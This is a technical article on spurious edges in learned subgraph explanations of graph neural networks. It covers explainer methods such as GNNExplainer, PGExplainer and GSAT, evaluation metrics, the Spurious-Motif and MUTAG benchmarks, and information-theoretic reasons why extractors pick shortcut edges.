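# Spurious edges in learned subgraph explanations of graph neural networks

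## How a learned explainer selects a subgraph

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that makes predictions from graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A subgraph explanation presents some of a graph's edges as the reason for the GNN's prediction. In the methods discussed here, a trained component called the extractor selects these edges by giving every edge an importance score. A spurious edge is one that the explanation wrongly shows as important. According to *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022), explanations matter in chemistry because knowing which group of atoms produces a property can guide further experiments. A spurious edge would direct those experiments at the wrong atoms.

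### Graphs and message passing

In a molecular graph each node starts with a vector of features, for instance a code for its element. A GNN then updates these vectors in layers. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, split a layer into three steps. The network computes a message for each pair of joined nodes, combines the messages that arrive at each node, and calculates the node's new vector from the combined message and the old vector. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs*, write this as

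$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{UP}\left(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\left(\{h_j^{(l-1)} : v_j \in \mathcal{N}_i\}\right)\right)$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $i$ after layer $l$, $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of its neighbours, AGG combines their vectors (often by a sum) and UP produces the new one. After one layer the vector of a nitrogen atom reflects the atoms bonded to it, and after three layers it reflects atoms up to three bonds away. Information travels only along edges, which is why a set of edges can serve as an explanation at all.

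Graph classification assigns one label to a whole graph. To do this, the GNN needs a readout, which combines all the node vectors into one, for example by adding them up. A final layer converts that vector into a probability for each class. The most common real-world test case in this literature is MUTAG, a dataset of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Chemists associate the effect with the nitro group, NO₂, so a good explanation of the prediction "mutagenic" should usually contain that group's bonds.

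### From a choice to a score

Selecting a subgraph means keeping or dropping each edge, so a graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ candidate subgraphs. MUTAG molecules have about 31 bonds on average, which gives a typical molecule about two billion candidates. Extractors avoid searching through them by replacing the yes-or-no choice for each edge with a score between 0 and 1. Together, these scores form the edge mask.

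During message passing, the GNN multiplies each neighbour's contribution by the score of the connecting edge. A score of 1 leaves the message intact, 0 effectively deletes the edge, and 0.3 scales the message to 30 per cent. Because the GNN's output changes smoothly with the scores, gradient descent can adjust them as it adjusts a network's weights. Finally, the user keeps the edges that score above a threshold, or the top $K$.

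### Fitting an explainer to a frozen GNN

A post-hoc explainer takes a GNN that somebody has already trained and leaves its parameters alone. GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, first runs the GNN on the full graph and records the predicted class $\hat{y}$. It then attaches one free parameter to each edge and passes these parameters through a sigmoid function $\sigma$, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If $A$ is the adjacency matrix (the table of which nodes are joined) and $M$ now stands for the matrix of free parameters, the masked graph is $A \odot \sigma(M)$, an entry-by-entry product. The frozen GNN receives this masked graph, and gradient descent changes $M$ to minimise

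$$-\log P_\Phi\left(\hat{y} \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\right)$$

plus two penalties. $P_\Phi$ is the probability that the GNN assigns. One penalty grows with the sum of the mask and so favours small explanations. The other grows when scores sit near the middle of the range, and so drives them towards 0 or 1. Thresholding then gives the subgraph. (GNNExplainer can also mask node features in the same way.)

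The derivation of this procedure treats the mask as the average of many random subgraphs, which is valid only if the loss is convex. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is not convex for neural networks, and justify the procedure with experiments in which the minimisation often reached good explanations.

GNNExplainer has to start afresh for every graph. PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, proposed a year later, instead trains one small network to score the edges of any graph. For the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ it takes the two final node vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ from the frozen GNN and computes

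$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\left([z_i; z_j]\right)$$

where MLP is an ordinary multi-layer network and the brackets join the two vectors end to end. The number of parameters does not grow with the graph, and a trained PGExplainer scores a new molecule without any retraining. Luo and colleagues measured speeds up to 108 times those of GNNExplainer. One consequence of the formula is that the score depends on the edge only through its two endpoints, whose vectors already contain information from the surrounding atoms.

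PGExplainer also brings the continuous score closer to a real choice. It treats $\omega_{ij}$ as the log-odds of keeping the edge, draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, and sets the edge's weight to

$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature. Suppose $\omega_{ij} = 1.5$, which corresponds to keeping the edge with probability 0.82. A draw of $\epsilon = 0.1$ gives a weight of 0.33 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.001 at $\tau = 0.1$, while a draw of $\epsilon = 0.5$ gives 0.82 at $\tau = 1$ and practically 1 at $\tau = 0.1$. At low temperature, the edge is therefore almost fully present in about 82 per cent of draws and almost absent in the rest, but the formula still has a gradient. Luo and colleagues call the distribution of these weights the binary concrete distribution. Training adjusts the scoring network,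 over the whole set of graphs at once, to reduce the difference between the GNN's prediction on each full graph and its predictions on several such random masked versions.

### Training the extractor and the classifier together

A self-interpretable GNN explains its own predictions rather than those of an earlier model. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture that most of these systems share. One GNN, the extractor, scores every edge, and a second, the classifier, predicts the label from the masked graph. Training minimises the sum of two losses, one for wrong labels and one for masks that exceed a limit, and updates both networks at every step. The classifier can therefore adapt to masked graphs, unlike a frozen GNN, whose training data may contain nothing like a graph with most of its edges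 removed.

The designs differ mainly in the limit. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, distinguish four common kinds:

- GAT, a graph attention network, has no explicit limit and trains its edge weights on the classification loss alone.
- CAL adds a loss that holds predictions from the leftover edges close to a uniform guess, and another that requires the right label when leftovers from a different graph replace the original ones.
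- SMGNN penalises size, measured as the total edge score divided by the number of edges.
- GSAT, the method of Miao and colleagues, penalises information.

The GSAT limit needs more explanation, because it allows a large subgraph. The extractor gives each edge a probability $p$, and during training the system keeps or drops the edge at random with that probability. The penalty for one edge is

$$p \log \frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

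where $r$ is a constant, 0.7 by default. An edge with $p = 0.7$ costs nothing. Raising $p$ to 1 costs 0.36 and lowering it to 0 costs 1.20. Left to the penalty alone, every edge would therefore flicker on and off at the same rate, and the pattern of kept edges would reveal nothing about which of them matter. The classification loss works against this wherever the random loss of an edge damages the prediction. Edges whose probability has risen close to 1 make up the explanation.

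### The common objective

Cai and colleagues give a single formula that covers nearly all of these methods. For a graph $G$, choose the subgraph $S$ that solves

$$\max_{S \subseteq G} I(S;Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |S| \le K \ \ \text{or} \ \ I(S;G) \le \gamma$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as $I(S;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid S)$, where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ and $H(Y \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $S$ is known. If half of all molecules are mutagenic, the uncertainty about the label is one bit. A subgraph that determines the label has one bit of mutual information with it, and a subgraph equally common in both classes has none.

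The constraint caps either the number of edges in the subgraph at $K$ or the information that the subgraph carries about the full graph at $\gamma$. These limits are not equivalent. For example, a six-carbon ring present in every molecule of a dataset uses six edges but provides almost no information about which molecule it came from. In practice, most methods replace the constraint with a penalty, whose weight $\beta$ sets the trade-off between prediction and limiting the subgraph's size or information.

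In GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, $Y$ is the frozen GNN's prediction, right or wrong, whereas in a self-interpretable GNN it is the true label. (Ying and colleagues note that the true label can replace the prediction, but only to answer the different question of how to make the model predict a desired class.) Suppose a GNN classifies a harmless molecule as mutagenic. PGExplainer searches for the edges that reproduce the mistake, whereas training a self-interpretable GNN on that molecule rewards edges from which the classifier can predict "harmless". Both objectives reward prediction, which does not guarantee that they select the right edges.

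### Tests of an explanation

Two tests of an explanation require only the model itself. An explanation is *sufficient* if the model makes the same prediction from the subgraph alone as from the full graph, and *necessary* if the prediction changes when the subgraph is removed. In *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) define the probability of sufficiency (PS) as the percentage of graphs whose explanation is sufficient, and the probability of necessity (PN) as the percentage whose explanation is necessary.

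Each test is easy to pass on its own. The whole graph is always sufficient but explains nothing. Tan and colleagues show a mutagenic molecule in which removing three edges breaks up a nitrobenzene structure (a carbon ring with a nitro group) and flips the prediction, although those edges are only part of the structure. In their measurements on a subset of MUTAG, GNNExplainer reached a PS of 97 per cent and a PN of 72 per cent with 15 edges per explanation. CF-GNNExplainer, a variant that searches for edges whose removal changes the prediction, reached a PN of 96 per cent but a PS of only 7 per cent, with about 8 edges. Tan and colleagues' own method, which optimises for both, scored 100 and 97 per cent with 15 edges.

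Many papers report the same two tests as changes in probability. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, defines Fidelity+ as the drop in the predicted probability when the important part is removed (higher is better) and Fidelity− as the drop when only the important part is kept (lower is better). The protocol is still in use in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), which holds all methods to the same explanation size. Both scores assume that the GNN predicts reliably on partial graphs, which *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) calls an impractical assumption.

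The third measure, edge AUC, requires a ground truth, which is a list of the edges that ought to be in the explanation. Edge AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ground-truth edge has a higher score than a randomly chosen other edge. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ground truth is easy to obtain for synthetic data. In BA-2Motifs, for example, the label depends on whether a house-shaped or a ring-shaped piece is attached to a random graph, and the edges of that piece are the ground truth. On this dataset, Miao and colleagues measured an average edge AUC over ten runs of 0.67 for GNNExplainer, 0.85 for PGExplainer and 0.99 for GSAT.

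Researchers disagree about the ground truth for real molecules. When GNNExplainer highlights carbon rings in MUTAG, Ying and colleagues count it as a success. Luo and colleagues count the same rings as an error because the rings occur in both classes, and they accept only NO₂ and the amino group NH₂. Tan and colleagues also reject NH₂, because it needs an activation step that the studies behind the dataset did not include. They accept only a nitro group on a benzene ring. By their count, only 448 of the 2,401 mutagenic molecules have one, so their test subset leaves out the other mutagens.

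### An example with five edges

Take the molecule 1-nitropropane without its hydrogens: three carbons in a chain, a nitrogen at the end, and two oxygens on the nitrogen. Let a toy GNN have a single layer in which every oxygen sends the message 1 along its bond and every other atom sends 0. The readout adds up all the messages to give $s$, and the probability of "mutagenic" is $\sigma(4s - 5)$. (The rule serves the arithmetic and is not chemistry.) On the full graph $s = 2$ and the probability is 0.95. Now suppose that an extractor has produced these scores:

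| Bond | Score | In the nitro group |
|---|---|---|
| C1–C2 | 0.10 | no |
| C2–C3 | 0.30 | no |
| C3–N | 0.85 | no |
| N–O1 | 0.90 | yes |
| N–O2 | 0.80 | yes |

Masking multiplies each message by its score, so $s$ falls to 0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70 and the probability to 0.86. The prediction loss is $-\log 0.86$, or 0.15. The scores total 2.95, so a size penalty of 0.05 per unit of score adds another 0.15 to the loss. Setting C3–N to 0 would lower the size penalty by 0.04 and leave the prediction unchanged, since that bond does not involve an oxygen. Setting N–O1 to 0 would lower the size penalty by about as much but raise the prediction loss to 1.95. Further training should therefore remove C3–N and keep N–O1.

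If training stops before that happens, a user who keeps the top three bonds gets C3–N along with the two N–O bonds. These three alone give a probability of 0.95, so the explanation is sufficient. Without them the probability is 0.007, so it is also necessary. It passes both tests even though C3–N has no effect on the output, because the tests keep or remove the three bonds together. A user who keeps only the top two gets N–O1 and C3–N, which alone give a probability of 0.27, so the prediction flips and the explanation is no longer sufficient. Edge AUC compares each of the two N–O bonds with each of the three other bonds. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, but C3–N ranks above N–O2, so the edge AUC is 0.83.

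## What it means for an edge to be spurious

In the nitropropane example, the C3–N bond is spurious because the toy GNN doesn't use it. Researchers also call an edge spurious when a GNN uses it but it only correlates with the true label. Other edges enter an explanation because the masked graph happens to give the same output as the full graph. Papers often treat these faults as one, although they have different causes.

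### Spurious for the task

An edge is spurious for the task if it correlates with the label without helping to determine it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, make this precise by splitting each graph into a causal part $C$ and a remainder $S$, such that

$$Y = f_Y(C), \qquad Y \perp S \mid C$$

The first statement means that the causal part alone determines the label $Y$. The second means that $S$ gives no further information about $Y$ once $C$ is known.

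$S$ can still predict the label if it correlates with $C$. This happens when $C$ influences $S$, or when a common cause influences both. Suppose one laboratory supplied most of the nitro compounds in a dataset and worked mainly with chlorinated molecules. Bonds to chlorine would then predict "mutagenic" even if chlorine had no effect on mutation.

In real data the causal part is rarely known for certain. Wu and colleagues therefore built Spurious-Motif, a synthetic dataset of 18,000 graphs. Each graph consists of a small pattern, the motif, attached to a base graph. The motif is a Cycle, a House or a Crane, and its type is the label. The base is a Tree, a Ladder or a Wheel. With both lists numbered 0, 1 and 2 in that order, the training set contains the three motifs in equal proportion, and the base for a motif of type $C$ follows the distribution

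$$P(S) = b \cdot \mathbf{1}[S = C] + \frac{1-b}{2} \cdot \mathbf{1}[S \neq C]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each motif thus has a partner: Tree for Cycle, Ladder for House and Wheel for Crane. At a bias of $b = 0.9$, about 900 of every 1,000 House graphs have a Ladder as their base, 50 have a Tree and 50 have a Wheel. The standard training sets use $b$ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For testing, Cai and colleagues set $b = 1/3$, which makes the base independent of the motif.

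A classifier that looked only at the base and guessed its partner would be right on 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the training graphs, depending on $b$. The mutual information between the base and the label is 0.08, 0.40 or 1.02 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to determine the label. On the test graphs the same classifier would be right a third of the time, no better than chance. A classifier that recognised the motif would be right every time in both sets.

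However, a low test score does not prove that a GNN relies on the base. Wu and colleagues' test set also included graphs with larger bases, and a GNN with ordinary training scored only 43 per cent on it even when its training data were balanced.

Whether an edge is spurious for the task depends on the dataset as well as the graph. For example, an edge in a Ladder is spurious in this sense when $b = 0.9$ but irrelevant when $b = 1/3$, because it then no longer correlates with the label.

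### Spurious for the model

An edge is spurious for the model if the explanation highlights it but the prediction does not depend on it. This definition does not involve the true label. Strictly, changing the edge must leave the GNN's output the same for every combination of the other edges. Removing edges one at a time is not a sufficient test, because two edges that can substitute for each other would both look unnecessary. The C3–N bond meets the strict definition because the toy GNN only adds up messages from oxygen atoms.

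If a GNN classifies Spurious-Motif graphs by their bases, the Ladder edges are spurious for the task but not for the model. Descriptions of the problem often miss this difference. Cai and colleagues describe the misleading parts of a graph as correlated with the label but "not causally responsible for the prediction", and add that they do not reflect the model's decision logic. That is true if the model relies on the motif, but if it relies on the Ladder, the Ladder is responsible for the prediction and reflects the decision logic. Wu and colleagues miss the same difference when they define a rationale as the features that best guide or explain the model's prediction, then score rationales by their overlap with the motif.

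### Spurious through masking

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, give an example from Graph-SST5, a dataset in which each graph is a sentence with words as nodes and grammatical relations as edges. In the example sentence, labeled "positive", a reviewer of the film *Sweet Home Alabama* expects it to win no Academy Awards but thinks it will win some hearts. They ran GNNExplainer on this sentence twice. The first run selected "definitely win some hearts" and the second selected "win academy awards".

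In the full sentence, the reviewer negates the second phrase to make a criticism. Without the negation it reads as praise, which probably explains why it preserved the positive prediction. The edges in this phrase are spurious through masking. The explainer selected them based on the GNN's output for the masked graph, but the GNN's output for the full graph has a different cause.

Zhao and colleagues identify two ways for this to happen. The GNN may extract different features from the masked graph and still arrive at the same class, as it seems to have done with the film review. Or the masked graph may be so unlike the training data that the output is unreliable. The toy GNN can illustrate the second case if it also adds 10 to the value inside the sigmoid whenever a molecule has no carbon–carbon bond, and every training molecule has at least one. The addition never affects training, and the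 full molecule still gets a probability of 0.95. If an explainer keeps only the C3–N bond, there are no oxygen messages and no carbon–carbon bonds, so the value is −5 + 10 = 5 and the probability is 0.99. The bond appears sufficient to explain "mutagenic", although it contributes nothing to the prediction on the full molecule.

An edge of this kind is usually spurious for the model as well. It deserves a separate name because it will pass a test that keeps only the selected subgraph. Such a test repeats the procedure that selected the edge.

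The notation adds to the confusion because Wu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both use $C$ and $S$ in their causal diagrams, but for different variables. In the diagram by Wu and colleagues, $C$ determines the *true label* and $S$ is the rest of the graph. In the diagram by Zhao and colleagues, $C$ stands for the features that produce the GNN's *prediction*, and $S$ for background factors such as the overall distribution of graphs. A method that recovers $C$ in one diagram need not recover it in the other.

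### When the GNN relies on the base

Suppose a GNN trained on data with $b = 0.9$ has learned to classify graphs by their bases. Given a House attached to a Ladder, it predicts "House". A post-hoc explainer then scores every Ladder edge 0.9 and every House edge 0.1. This explanation correctly shows that the model used the Ladder, but it is wrong about the task because the Ladder has no influence on the label.

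Its edge AUC is 0, since the ground truth consists of the House edges and all of them rank below all the Ladder edges. An explainer that highlighted the Ladder when the GNN had actually used the House would get the same 0. The possible combinations are:

| GNN relies on | Explainer highlights | Edge AUC | Right about the model | Right about the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | House | 1 | yes | yes |
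| House | Ladder | 0 | no | no |
| Ladder | Ladder | 0 | yes | no |
| Ladder | House | 1 | no | yes |

A low edge AUC is therefore not enough to tell whether the GNN or the explainer failed. The AUC can also be high when both failed, as in the last row, where the GNN learned the shortcut and the explainer misidentified what the GNN had learned. Real GNNs may also use the motif and the base together, which produces intermediate values that are even harder to interpret.

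Cai and colleagues' comparison table lists an edge AUC of 0.59 for GNNExplainer at $b = 0.9$, but not the accuracy of the GNN it was explaining. The low AUC could mean that GNNExplainer works badly, or that it correctly found the GNN's reliance on the bases.

On synthetic data, one can test whether the GNN relies on the base graph by attaching the same House motif to a Tree, a Ladder and a Wheel of similar size and comparing the three predictions. If the predictions change with the base, the GNN relies on it at least in part, and an explainer that highlights base edges may be explaining the GNN correctly.

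### The dispute over ground-truth edges

The same difficulty affects the standard way of evaluating post-hoc explainers. Tortorella (2025) describes it as using benchmark datasets with known ground-truth explanations to verify that the extracted subgraphs agree with the GNN's decision process. But the ground truth comes from the rule that generated the labels, so it describes the task rather than how the GNN makes its decisions.

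*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) objects that this comparison assumes the GNN uses the ground-truth edges. If the GNN reaches the right label in another way, the evaluation penalises an explainer that reports this correctly. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) also finds pitfalls in how researchers generate synthetic data and choose evaluation metrics.

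The objection does not depend on a deliberately planted shortcut like the one in Spurious-Motif. In BA-2Motifs, a GNN has at least two ways to tell houses from rings without using the whole motif:

- **It can use part of the motif.** A house has six edges, and three of them form the triangle of the roof. The ring contains no triangle. If the rest of the graph has none either, those three edges are enough to identify a house. An explainer that gave them a score of 1 and every other edge a score of 0 would describe such a GNN perfectly. Its edge AUC would be only 0.75, because the three remaining house edges tie with the edges outside the motif.
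- **It can use the absence of the other motif.** With only two classes, a GNN could learn to detect rings and answer "house" whenever it finds none. No edge of the house would then be the reason for the answer, yet an explainer that highlighted the house would get an edge AUC of 1.

If a molecule has two nitro groups, one may be enough for a confident prediction, even though a chemist's list of ground-truth bonds includes the bonds in both.

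Faber and colleagues still used ground truth, but in new benchmarks. The published code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* contains three, called infection, community and saturation. The saturation benchmark involves negative evidence, meaning parts of a graph that count against a class.

The older benchmarks still have some value. If a GNN is almost always right, and only the motifs distinguish the classes, then it must respond to some part of the motifs. An explainer that mostly highlights the rest of the graph is then probably wrong. This argument is stronger for BA-2Motifs than for Spurious-Motif at $b = 0.9$, where the GNN can also use the base to predict the class. The objection is also much weaker for self-interpretable GNNs when the aim is to find the causal subgraph, because edge AUC measures how well the extracted edges match that subgraph. It still does not measure whether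 the classifier uses the edges that the extractor shows.

### A GNN that prefers the wrong graphs

In *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, Köhler and Heindorf (2024) examined how far a GNN with high accuracy can depart from the intended rule, using a synthetic dataset with four types of node. They attached 1,000 houses to a random graph of 10,000 nodes, each house by a single edge. In every house, the top node has type A, the two middle nodes type B and the two bottom nodes type C. Nodes in the random graph have type A, B or C with probability 20 per cent each, and type D with probability 40 per cent. The GNN had to decide whether each B node belongs to a house, and it was right on 97 per cent of the test nodes.

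Köhler and Heindorf tested the GNN on generated graphs instead of masking existing ones. They used description logic, a formal language for describing classes of things, to write expressions such as "a B node joined to an A node and to a C node". For each expression, a program generated 100 matching graphs and recorded how strongly the GNN classified the B node as part of a house. A search then kept the highest-scoring expressions, extended each at random, and repeated the scoring.

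The winning graph scored 12.52. Graphs built from three correct descriptions of the house reached at most 2.35. The winner contained D nodes, which never occur in a house, and Köhler and Heindorf measured how its score changed when they removed all edges of one kind:

| Edges removed | Part of the house? | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 12.52 |
| B–D | no | 5.87 |
| A–B | yes | 7.75 |
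| B–B | yes | 8.08 |
| B–C | yes | 9.91 |
| A–D | no | 10.97 |
| C–C | yes | 12.52 |

The largest drop came from edges that do not belong to the motif, and Köhler and Heindorf conclude that the GNN had learned spurious correlations. The unchanged score for C–C may only mean that the winning graph had no such edges.

The construction of the dataset suggests a different reading. The GNN probably behaves erratically on graphs unlike those it was trained on, and the search probably found such a graph because it looked for extreme scores. A B node in the random graph has at least three neighbours, so the chance that at least one of them is a D node is about 78 per cent. A house has only one edge to the outside, so at most about 20 per cent of the B nodes in houses have a D neighbour. A B–D edge in the training data is therefore evidence against membership in a house, but in the winning graph it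 raises the score for membership.

Another result from the same experiment supports this reading. When Köhler and Heindorf selected expressions by how often they agreed with the GNN's predictions on ordinary graphs, the best ones agreed 97 per cent of the time and matched the house. They say that searching for the highest output finds outliers, whereas searching for agreement describes the model's general behaviour. The experiment still shows that high accuracy does not guarantee sensible behaviour on unusual graphs, which an explainer routinely produces when it removes most of a graph's edges.

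### What an auditor and a chemist need

For an auditor checking whether a GNN relies on shortcuts, the Ladder edges in the earlier example are the most valuable part of the explanation. A filter that removed them because they are spurious for the task would hide the GNN's reliance on the shortcut.

Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, base a repair procedure on this idea. An expert marks the nodes in explanations that the GNN should not rely on, and further training penalises the GNN's sensitivity to them. One test used random graphs in which one of two motifs determined the label, but nodes of a particular colour also revealed the label in the training set. Four types of GNN scored between 51 and 60 per cent on test graphs without the coloured nodes, where guessing would give about 50. With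 correct markings for all training graphs, the averages rose to between 71 and 74 per cent, although results varied by around 20 points between runs.

Those markings came from the known construction of the graphs, so the gain shows that corrections can help, but not how reliably an expert would spot the shortcut in an explanation. Younesian and colleagues also warn that correcting an explanation may not improve the model if the explanation does not accurately describe what the model does. An auditor therefore needs explanations free of edges that are spurious for the model or through masking, but wants to see edges that are spurious for the task.

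A chemist who uses a GNN to find out which atoms cause mutations needs the GNN to rely on the actual mechanism and the explanation to report this correctly. If the GNN relies on chlorine because of one laboratory's habits, an accurate explanation will point the chemist to the wrong atoms. If the explanation highlights the nitro group while the GNN uses something else, it would be correct by luck and would give the chemist no reason to trust an explanation for a molecule whose mechanism is still unknown.

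A post-hoc explainer cannot give the chemist both, because it does not change the GNN. Training a self-interpretable GNN can change what the model relies on, so this method might correct the fault of including an edge that is spurious for the task.

| An edge is spurious | Post-hoc explainer | Self-interpretable GNN |
|---|---|---|
| for the task | The fault lies with the GNN if the GNN uses the edge. The explanation should show it. | A central fault. The extractor should find the causal subgraph, and training can change its choice. |
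| for the model | A central fault. The explanation misreports the GNN. | Also a fault. The classifier may ignore edges that the extractor shows. |
| through masking | A serious risk, because the frozen GNN may never have seen masked graphs. | A smaller risk, because the classifier trains on masked graphs. |

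## Why rewarding prediction does not single out the causal edges

An extractor trained on the true labels can still select the wrong edges. Cai and colleagues explain such failures on Spurious-Motif by the bias: when $b$ is high, the base correlates strongly with the label, so models tend to rely on it. Written out in full, the argument is:

- The objective rewards a subgraph for the information it carries about the label.
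- The base carries information about the label.
- Therefore the extractor selects base edges.

Both premises are true, but they do not imply the conclusion. The objective rewards the subgraph with the *most* information, and in the benchmark's training sets the motif always has more than the base, so an extractor would pick the base only if something else went wrong.

### The information in the motif and the base

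The motif determines the label and therefore carries all $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits of the uncertainty about it. The base carries less. A graph with a Ladder belongs to the House class with probability $b$ and to each of the other two classes with probability $(1-b)/2$, which gives

$$I(\text{base};Y) = \log_2 3 + b\log_2 b + (1-b)\log_2\frac{1-b}{2}$$

At $b = 0.9$ the last two terms are −0.137 and −0.432, which leaves 1.016 bits. The other values are:

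| Bias $b$ | Bits in the base | Bits in the motif | Bits the motif adds once the base is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.085 | 1.585 | 1.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.404 | 1.585 | 1.181 |
| 0.9 | 1.016 | 1.585 | 0.569 |
| 1 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 |

A penalty on information does not change the order. Suppose only the type of each piece matters. The motif and the base then each carry 1.585 bits about the graph, and together they carry 2.154 bits at $b = 0.9$. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.5$, the motif scores 1.585 − 0.792 = 0.79, the base 0.22, the two together 0.51, and an empty subgraph 0. The motif scores highest for every $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1.

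An extractor should therefore return the motif even at $b = 0.9$ if it has unlimited data, a perfect optimiser, a budget that fits the motif, and labels that always agree with the motif. The comparison also assumes that the extractor does not use an irrelevant subgraph as a code for the label. Each of the four conditions, when it fails, lets in spurious edges for a different reason.

### Budgets that are too loose or too tight

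Suppose the budget allows ten edges and the graph is a House on a Ladder. The six edges of the House already determine the label, so the subgraph carries 1.585 bits about the label whether the extractor returns the House alone or adds any four Ladder edges. The objective gives all these subgraphs the same value, so it does not determine which one the extractor returns. Tai and colleagues likewise argue that a large budget lets some unimportant edges keep high scores.

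A tight budget causes a different problem, because the whole motif no longer fits. Suppose the largest motif fragment within the budget can identify a Cycle but cannot distinguish a House from a Crane. This fragment carries 0.918 bits of information about the label. If an equally small fragment of the base is enough to recognise the base's type, it carries 1.016 bits at $b = 0.9$ and predicts the label better than the motif fragment. At $b = 0.7$ the base fragment carries only 0.404 bits, and the motif fragment is the better predictor.

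Tai and colleagues trained SMGNN, the method that penalises size, on BA-2Motifs with increasing penalty weights to measure how shrinking the budget affects accuracy. Accuracy stayed at about 95 to 97 per cent under weak penalties, then fell to 93 per cent at a weight of 0.5 and to 81 per cent at a weight of 1. This shows that a tight budget removes information the classifier needs, but because BA-2Motifs has no planted shortcut, it does not show that the extractor replaces the lost edges with spurious ones.

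A single budget can also be too loose for one graph and too tight for another. Miao and colleagues give the example of solubility in water, where the groups that make a molecule insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to a structure with ten carbons. One bond attaches the chlorine, but joining ten carbons takes at least nine. A budget of nine edges therefore leaves room for eight other edges in the chlorinated molecule, while a budget of one edge includes only one bond of the carbon structure.

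### Ties between the motif and the base

At $b = 1$, Houses and Ladders always occur together. Each piece carries 1.585 bits of information about the label, so no amount of such data can show which one determines it. A size penalty would favour the smaller piece, whether or not it is the causal one.

Causal and spurious edges can predict the label equally well even without a perfect correlation. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, study graphs made of two pieces, with a binary label. Suppose the causal piece disagrees with the label in 20 per cent of graphs, while the other piece disagrees in 10 per cent of graphs from one laboratory and 30 per cent from another. If the laboratories contribute equally and nobody records which graph came from where, both pieces disagree with the label in 20 per cent of the combined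 graphs.

If the roles are reversed, so that the piece with the varying error rate is the causal one, the pooled data have exactly the same distribution. An algorithm given only these data must give the same answer in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them. Chen, Bian and colleagues prove this for any learning algorithm. A record of which laboratory supplied each graph would help, but better optimisation or more data of the same kind would not.

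### Bases that are easier to learn

Even when the motif carries more information, a network trained by gradient descent may learn to recognise the base first. Before training, a classifier that gives each class a probability of one third has a loss of 1.585 bits per graph. At $b = 0.9$, learning to recognise the base lowers the loss to 0.569 bits. Learning the motif can then lower the loss by at most 0.569 bits, so the incentive to learn it is about a third of what it was at the start.

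Most of that remaining loss comes from a few graphs. When the base matches the motif, a classifier that uses only the base has a loss of 0.15 bits. When it does not match, the loss is 4.32 bits, but this happens in just 10 per cent of graphs. A network that recognises motifs poorly may therefore continue to rely on the base despite these errors. This explanation is much weaker at $b = 0.5$, because the base removes only 5 per cent of the initial loss.

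The base may well be easier to recognise than the motif. A Ladder repeats the same small pattern along its whole length, so it influences many node vectors, while a House has only five nodes.

Miao and colleagues trained two ordinary GNNs without an extractor on Spurious-Motif, and the choice of network made a large difference. One was a two-layer GIN, which sums the vectors of a node's neighbours. The other was a four-layer PNA, which combines them in several ways, such as by their mean and their maximum. As $b$ rose from 0.5 to 0.9, GIN scored 39.9, 39.0 and 38.6 per cent on the test graphs, and PNA scored 68.2, 66.4 and 61.4 per cent. Both networks had the same information in their training data, so that information cannot explain the gap of more than 20 points.

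These accuracies do not prove that GIN had learned the bases. Miao and colleagues used Wu and colleagues' standard test set, which has larger bases that reduced accuracy even after training on balanced data. With only two layers, GIN may have failed to recognise the motifs. Its accuracy was also almost as low at $b = 0.5$, where the base was of little use for predicting the label.

The rest of the evidence that GNNs rely on shortcuts because they are easy to learn is suggestive. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, trained GNNs to tell graphs with a house from graphs with a cycle, and found that accuracy fell sharply as the bias in the data grew. They attribute this to overfitting to shortcuts. But a stronger bias also makes the shortcut more predictive of the label, so the experiment does not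 show whether the GNNs relied on it because it was easy to learn or because it was informative.

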